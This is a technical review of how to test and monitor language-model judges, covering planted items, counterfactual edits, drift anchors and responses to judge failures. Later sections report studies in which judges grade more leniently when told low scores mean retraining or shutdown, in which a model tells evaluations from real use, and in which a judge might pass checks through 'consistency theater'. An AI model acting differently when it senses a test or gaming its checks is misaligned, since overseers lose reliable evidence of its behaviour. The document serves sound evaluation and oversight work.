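Each check catches some kinds of inattention and misses others, so a developer has to combine several. Cheap tests should come first, because a judge that fails before it starts work does no damage. Suppose a company wants a language model to check 10,000 summaries of annual reports every week. It could proceed in five steps:

1. List the evidence that each verdict must depend on.
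2. Test candidate judges with duplicates, removed evidence and edited evidence, and reject those that fail.
3. Mix planted items into the live work.
4. Watch for changes in the pattern of verdicts.
5. When a check fails, find the cause before choosing a response.

### Choosing and qualifying a judge

The list of evidence should include both changes that ought to reverse a verdict and changes that ought not to affect it, because these become the test cases.

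| Part of the case | Change that should reverse the verdict | Change that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Profits rose instead of falling | A different postal address |
| Summary | It puts sales growth at 21% instead of 12% | It gives the same figure in different words |
| Rubric | It now permits rounding errors, and the summary has no other fault | It states the same rule in different words |

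Some of the work may not need a judge. In DeShong and colleagues' screening procedure for their dental hygiene coach, code handles the checks that need a known right answer, and judges score only what a rubric can define.

If the judge compares responses, duplicates are the easiest first test. For the blind baseline, the developer runs each case with the right report, with no report and with another company's report. The wrong report matters because Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged more errors with an unrelated source than with none. Counterfactual edits come last because they take the most work. They need control edits and a separate test of whether the judge can detect errors in unedited cases.

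A pass applies only to the task and setup tested. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), judges held up well on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts but were more fragile when they scored essays from 1 to 6. Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of the model, the prompt template, the rubric, the generation settings, the software that reads the answer and the system that serves the model, so changing any of these makes it a different judge.

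Reward models allow a finer test because their scores can move without changing which response wins. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, made irrelevant changes to prompts and responses and measured how much each model's confidence in the better response dropped. Their measure of severity is

effect size = average drop / standard deviation of the drops.

To check whether the result could be due to chance, they randomly reverse the signs of the drops many times and count how often the result is as large as the real one. A model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a tolerance the user sets. They also correct for the number of tests, because ten independent tests at the 5% level would wrongly fail a sound model at least once about 40% of the time.

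On chat prompts, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of 26 reward models, while odd spacing around punctuation did so for only three. Zang and colleagues then used five low-risk and five high-risk reward models to train chatbots, with and without such changes in the training data. The higher a reward model's risk score, the more the changes harmed its chatbot (a rank correlation of −0.881), though selecting only low-risk and high-risk models tends to exaggerate a correlation. A reward model whose scores did not depend on the prompt or the response would pass this audit, so developers also need edits that should reverse the ranking.

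### How many test items are enough

If a judge fails a share *p* of items, it has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* of them in a row. The highest failure rate that leaves a 5% chance of a perfect score is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For the 102 pairs of duplicates on which several judges made no mistakes, this gives an upper bound of 2.9% on the failure rate. The approximation 3/*n* is close enough for most purposes. A judge would have to pass 299 items without a failure to bring the bound below 1%. The calculation assumes that the items are a random sample of the cases the judge will see, but items from a public benchmark are not.

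Developers also need enough planted items to expose judges that neglect only some of their cases. A judge that ignores 10% of its cases and gets half of those right by luck will fail 5% of planted items. It has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of passing 30 items without a failure, and the developer needs 59 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* guaranteed each annotator at least two attention checks per phase, but two items would expose this judge only 10% of the time.

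But a single failure doesn't prove inattention. An attentive judge that gets 2% of planted items wrong has a 70% chance of failing at least one of 59. Using more items and allowing a few failures works better. If the inattentive judge also gets 2% of the cases it reads wrong, it fails 5% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8% of items. With 200 items and up to seven failures allowed, about 5% of attentive judges would fail the test and about 3.5% of inattentive ones would pass.

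At three planted items per 100 cases, collecting 200 planted items takes about 6,700 cases. The summary judge would grade that many in less than a week, but a person who grades 100 cases a day would need about three months. Companies can therefore monitor a model much more closely than they can monitor any one annotator.

### Planted items and monitoring in live work

The best planted items are real cases with one small change. *EngTrace* (2025) built 120 of them from correct solutions to engineering problems. Half had one digit changed in an intermediate value, and the other half had a rule or formula misstated with no digits changed. Each judge saw the altered and original steps separately and got credit only if it flagged the altered step but not the original, so a judge that flagged everything got no credit. The four LLM judges labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules as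 errors, a weakness that a test with only altered digits would have missed.

Feedback on planted items can also train people, as it does airport screeners, but not an LLM judge that receives each case separately.

If monitoring shows the share of summaries judged accurate rising from 90% to 96%, either the summaries have improved or the judge has become more lenient. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes using anchor items to tell these apart. Anchor items are a fixed set of human-labeled cases that the developer selects before monitoring starts and uses for nothing else. Because the anchors never change, the judge must have changed if its verdicts on them shift by more than the normal variation between runs. Anchors are particularly important for a company that rents a model over the internet, because the provider may update the model without notice.

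Fixed anchors can't reveal problems with new kinds of case. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly human review of about 300 explanations that a system wrote for its recommendations. The sample favours newer products and includes explanations that the system served unchanged, revised before serving, or dropped. Without the dropped ones, reviewers would never find good explanations that the judge rejected. The relabelled cases then join the data for tuning and testing the judges.

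*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests numerical thresholds, such as an alert when results on fixed cases move more than 5% from their baseline and a formal review when people override more than 15% of verdicts. Reviewers who approve whatever the AI judge decides will also produce a low override rate, so a low rate isn't reassuring by itself.

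### The dental coach screening

DeShong and colleagues' procedure has six stages, each with a decision rule. They used it to screen three judges that a college could run on its own computers, and compared them with two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Stage | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the criteria | What should the judges score? | Seven criteria, such as correctness and safety |
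| 2. Audit the scores | Are any missing, off the scale or constant? | All five judges kept, with some scores rounded or flagged |
| 3. Compare judges | Do the local judges rank responses much as the commercial ones do? | Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B kept, Granite-4.2-30B dropped |
| 4. Test for bias | Does a judge favour its own model family? | None detected |
| 5. Test the decision | Does the choice of coach depend on the judge? | No clear winner between two coaches |
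| 6. Consult experts | Do the judges agree with dental hygienists? | Proposed only |

The audit corresponds to monitoring patterns, but no stage deliberately removes or changes evidence. The closest test was the comparison with the 35 responses that had run on into nonsense, and it had no pass mark. DeShong and colleagues dropped Granite because it agreed too little with the commercial judges, not because it failed to give those responses lower relevance scores.

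The commercial judges served as a reference, so their weaknesses had little effect on the screening. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the broken responses slightly higher for completeness than the intact ones (0.81 against 0.78). It also flagged invented claims in 39 responses where no other judge did. Those flags may be false alarms or errors that the other judges missed, and only an expert could tell which.

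In deciding which judges to keep, DeShong and colleagues counted a local judge as similar on a criterion if its agreement with the commercial judges did not differ significantly from those judges' agreement with each other. Smaller samples make differences harder to detect, so a judge could pass more easily on 50 responses than on 400, a weakness they partly acknowledge.

The expert stage is the most important omission. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training scenarios and reference answers, and no dental hygienist checked them or graded any of the coaches' responses. Under the plan, experts would grade the responses without seeing the judges' scores, and a judge would be kept if it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

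Expert labels contain mistakes too, which distort the judge's measured error rates. Let θ be the share of good responses. Let *s* and *a* be the shares of good and bad responses that the judge accepts, and let *s_H* and *a_H* be the same shares for the expert. If their errors are independent given the truth, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) assumes, then

P(both accept) = *s_H* × *s*θ + *a_H* × *a*(1 − θ)

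P(only the judge accepts) = (1 − *s_H*) × *s*θ + (1 − *a_H*) × *a*(1 − θ).

Suppose half the responses are good, the judge accepts 90% of good ones and 20% of bad ones, and the expert accepts 90% and 10%. The judge and the expert then both accept 41.5% of all responses, and the judge accepts another 13.5% that the expert rejects. Measured against the expert's labels, the judge appears to accept 83% of good responses and 27% of bad ones, which is worse than its true performance. A developer who knows the expert's error rates can solve the equations for these two probabilities to recover the judge's true acceptance rates. If the expert and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, the judge may instead look better than it is, and this correction won't help.

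### How many flags are right

Some checks flag individual verdicts, for example because an annotator answered too fast or a model's verdict didn't change after a relevant edit to the case. Suppose a check catches 80% of inattentive verdicts and wrongly flags 5% of attentive ones. Whether to trust its flags depends on how common inattention is.

| Per 1,000 verdicts | 10% inattentive | 1% inattentive |
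|---|---|---|
| Inattentive verdicts flagged | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
| Attentive verdicts flagged | 45 of 900 | 49.5 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 14% |

As judges improve, the same check produces mostly false alarms. If a second, equally good check had to agree and the two made independent errors, the share of flagged verdicts that were actually inattentive would rise from 14% to 72%, but the checks would together catch only 64% of inattentive verdicts. Their errors are seldom independent, because a hard case can cause both to err.

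### Responding to a failure

Discarding the failed verdicts is the simplest response, but when inattention is rare, most of the discarded verdicts will be sound. Discarding can also make a judge look better than it is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 210 answers, and the software couldn't fully read its output for 30 of them. On the other 180, 96.1% of its pass-or-fail decisions were right at one pass mark. If the 30 count as errors, the figure falls to 82.4%. The failures were also unevenly spread, so discarding them removed every answer to two of the 15 questions.

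Repeating a question works well for people, as it did when Oppenheimer and colleagues made students retake a failed attention check, but a model may give the same answer again. When DeShong and colleagues reran cases with missing scores at a temperature of zero, the local judges produced the same unreadable output. Adding a warning to the prompt can reduce missed errors, but it may bring back false alarms. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether documents were current, using the texts and a record that sometimes had gaps. Three of the four judges missed fewer errors when the prompt warned them about the record or gave it less authority, but their false alarms returned to about the same level as with the texts alone. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two case by case.

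Down-weighting keeps some of the information in a weak judge's verdicts. If judges make independent errors on two equally likely answers, the best weight for one that is right with probability *q* is

weight = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker judges to outvote the stronger one. But an inattentive judge is mostly right on ordinary cases and wrong on unusual ones, so a weight based on its average accuracy is too high for the unusual cases, which matter most. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) recommends recalibrating judges that score too generously or too harshly. Recalibration corrects a shift in criterion but can't add information that is missing from the scores.

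Sending flagged verdicts to a person makes better use of an unreliable check. If 1% of the 10,000 weekly summaries get an inattentive verdict, the check will send about 575 summaries to reviewers, including 80 with inattentive verdicts. Some of those 80 verdicts will be right by luck, but this is far less work than reviewing everything. The reviewer should decide before seeing the judge's answer. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), a person and the judge label each sampled conversation independently, and only disagreements go to a stronger reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning. This process misses errors that the person and the judge share.

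Some systems instead escalate to a stronger model. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes one in which a cheap judge passes a case on when its confidence is low. Prior-driven verdicts can be very confident, so many would never reach the second judge. The second judge may also make the same error. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges reviewed 84 confident errors by a cheaper kind of judge and repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible reason is that the official labels departed from the written criteria, in which case all the judges had read the criteria correctly.

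Replacing the judge is the most drastic response, and it may not address the cause. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), GPT-5.2 graded students' oral-style exams turn by turn as they chatted with an AI examiner. Claude Fable 5 later regraded the full transcripts and gave the same grade in only 14 of 40 cases. GPT-5.2 had awarded the top grade 20 times, and Claude did so twice. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 regrade the full transcripts as well, and found that the difference came from the grading method. A new model grading turn by turn would probably have had the same problem.

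Even an upgrade within one model family needs testing. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score proposals for machine-learning research. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selections in the top 30% changed. It had still read the proposals, since its written comments were specific to each one. When it only had to list defects, it also found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, whereas the old version had found slightly fewer in the flawed ones. The new version lost this information when it turned its assessment into a score.

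Zhang and Yang match the remedy to the type of change:

- If all scores move by a similar amount and the order stays the same, recalibrate them.
- If the order changes, rescore the old cases with the new judge.
- If the scores bunch on one value, don't use the new judge for that task.

About 200 test calls were enough to diagnose the type. The thresholds were set after much of the data had been seen, but the rule gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) adds a comparison of the judges' errors, because a replacement judge that makes the same mistakes as the rest of the panel contributes little.

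### Describing the evidence before scoring

A developer can also redesign the task so that the evidence is harder to skip. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) had a multimodal judge work in a fixed order. The judge described the images, listed the claims in each response, checked each claim against those descriptions, and assessed both responses against the criteria before giving scores.

With no extra training, this prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B from 62.4% to 66.2% on judging edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each figure comes from 500 cases. If the two prompts led to different results in a fifth of the cases, the margin of error on each gain would be about ±3.9 points, so the 1.7-point gain on visual reasoning could easily be chance and the 3.8-point gain on edited images is borderline. Zou and colleagues' method of correcting the answers before comparing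 them produced gains of 2.6 to 9.8 points on other benchmarks.

To test whether the procedure used the images, Kumar, Feng and Tang also gave the untrained model blank images and images from other cases. Accuracy fell close to chance with both. The wrong images lowered accuracy more than the blank ones, presumably because the model described them correctly and the responses then didn't match its descriptions.

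This repair makes the judge more likely to have the relevant facts in front of it when it decides, but it can still decide against them. Xu's fact-checking judges often took one side just after listing evidence for the other. So a developer should rerun the counterfactual edits with the new prompt to see whether the verdict follows the description.

### Judges that know the stakes

All these checks assume that the judge treats test cases and real cases alike. It may not if its context reveals what its verdicts are for. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling judges what would happen to the model they were judging. In one version low scores would lead to retraining, in another low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, and in a third high scores would lead to release to millions of users. A neutral version mentioned no consequences.

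Three openly available judges labelled 1,520 responses safe or unsafe in each of the four versions, giving 18,240 judgments. The biggest effects were on borderline responses, such as an accurate description of dangerous chemical reactions that left out the safety warnings. The table shows how many borderline responses the judges called unsafe, for prompts from two safety benchmarks.

| Judge | Benchmark | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
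|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

On HarmBench, all three judges became more lenient, by up to 9.8 points, but the results on WildGuard were mixed. Across all four types of response, the share the judges called unsafe fell by an average of about 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard. Gupta and colleagues describe the leniency as consistent, which fits the HarmBench results much better than the WildGuard ones.

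It's also unclear that the stakes caused the leniency. The judges became lenient even when told that high scores would put the model in front of millions of people, which ought to make a judge stricter. The neutral version had no extra paragraph, so any added text headed "important context" might have had the same effect. An irrelevant control paragraph would have helped to settle this.

Gupta and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned the consequences in its reasoning across 4,560 judgments. They searched for keywords, including common words such as "consequence" and "production". Finding no matches in thousands of passages about harmful requests is surprising, so the search may not have worked as intended. Still, the finding fits the evidence that judges' explanations often leave out what influenced them.

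A developer can easily keep the consequences of a verdict out of the judge's prompt, much as clinical trials often keep the people who assess patients from knowing who received which treatment. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses this comparison to justify scoring the same answer with and without extra context, which measures how much the context affects the score. To test the effect of stakes, the developer would add a third version with a control paragraph.

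### Judges that recognise a test

A judge could also recognize a test from the content of the case. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

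The model being tested there was doing tasks rather than judging them, and GPT-5.2 was explicitly looking for tests. A model that can recognise tests also doesn't necessarily behave differently in them. But a judge that did would pass every planted item it recognised, and the developer would learn nothing about the rest of its work.

Williams and colleagues built realistic test cases from real conversations, removing identifying details and having the model regenerate the next reply. These cases were judged to be tests at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. Developers can build planted items from real cases in the same way. They should change as little as possible and send the items through the same software at the same times as everything else.

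Judges that open files and run programs also need a realistic environment. When Williams and colleagues had a model simulate the results of such actions, another model mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past results. A developer can run a similar test by asking a separate copy of the judge to pick out the planted items from a batch that also contains real ones. If it does much better than guessing, the planted items need to be more realistic.

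### Judges trained on the checks

Developers will train judges to pass these tests, which can produce judges that attend only to the details the tests check. If every counterfactual edit in training changes a number, the judge can learn to compare numbers and still ignore a missing "not". Its flip rate on new numerical edits would be high and would not reveal this failure.

Kumar, Feng and Tang trained their judge partly on a check of this kind. After the judge compared two responses, they swapped the order of the responses, along with the descriptions and claims it had already written, and rewarded the judge if it still preferred the same response. Before this training, the judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second, and afterwards it chose them about equally often. The trained judge scored 77.0% on a benchmark where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 70% and 76%.

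The judge became more accurate, but that doesn't establish that it relies more on the images. Kumar, Feng and Tang concede that a model could earn the reward with "consistency theater", meaning descriptions that fit together and swap correctly but have nothing to do with the image. They consider this difficult because the judge must commit to its descriptions before it assesses the responses. They ran their test with blank and mismatched images on the model before training, so the obvious next step would be to repeat it on the trained model.

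In general, a developer should keep some kinds of check out of training, not just some examples of each kind. A team that trains on swapped positions and edited numbers could test with removed documents, reversed criteria and answers to another question. If results improve on the trained kinds but not on the others, the judge has learned to pass the trained checks rather than to attend to the case. Public items are unreliable for this test because the judge may have seen them in training. Usami and colleagues note this possibility for their duplicates, which came from a public benchmark.

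Scores on held-out items also become less reliable as developers reuse the items, even if no judge trains on them. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and each prompt has a true pass rate of 90%. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 95% by luck, and the developer will choose it for that score. Regularly replacing planted items with new ones from recent work limits this problem and makes the items harder to memorise. A small reserve of items, which the developer uses only to confirm a final choice, gives a fairer estimate of how the chosen judge will perform.
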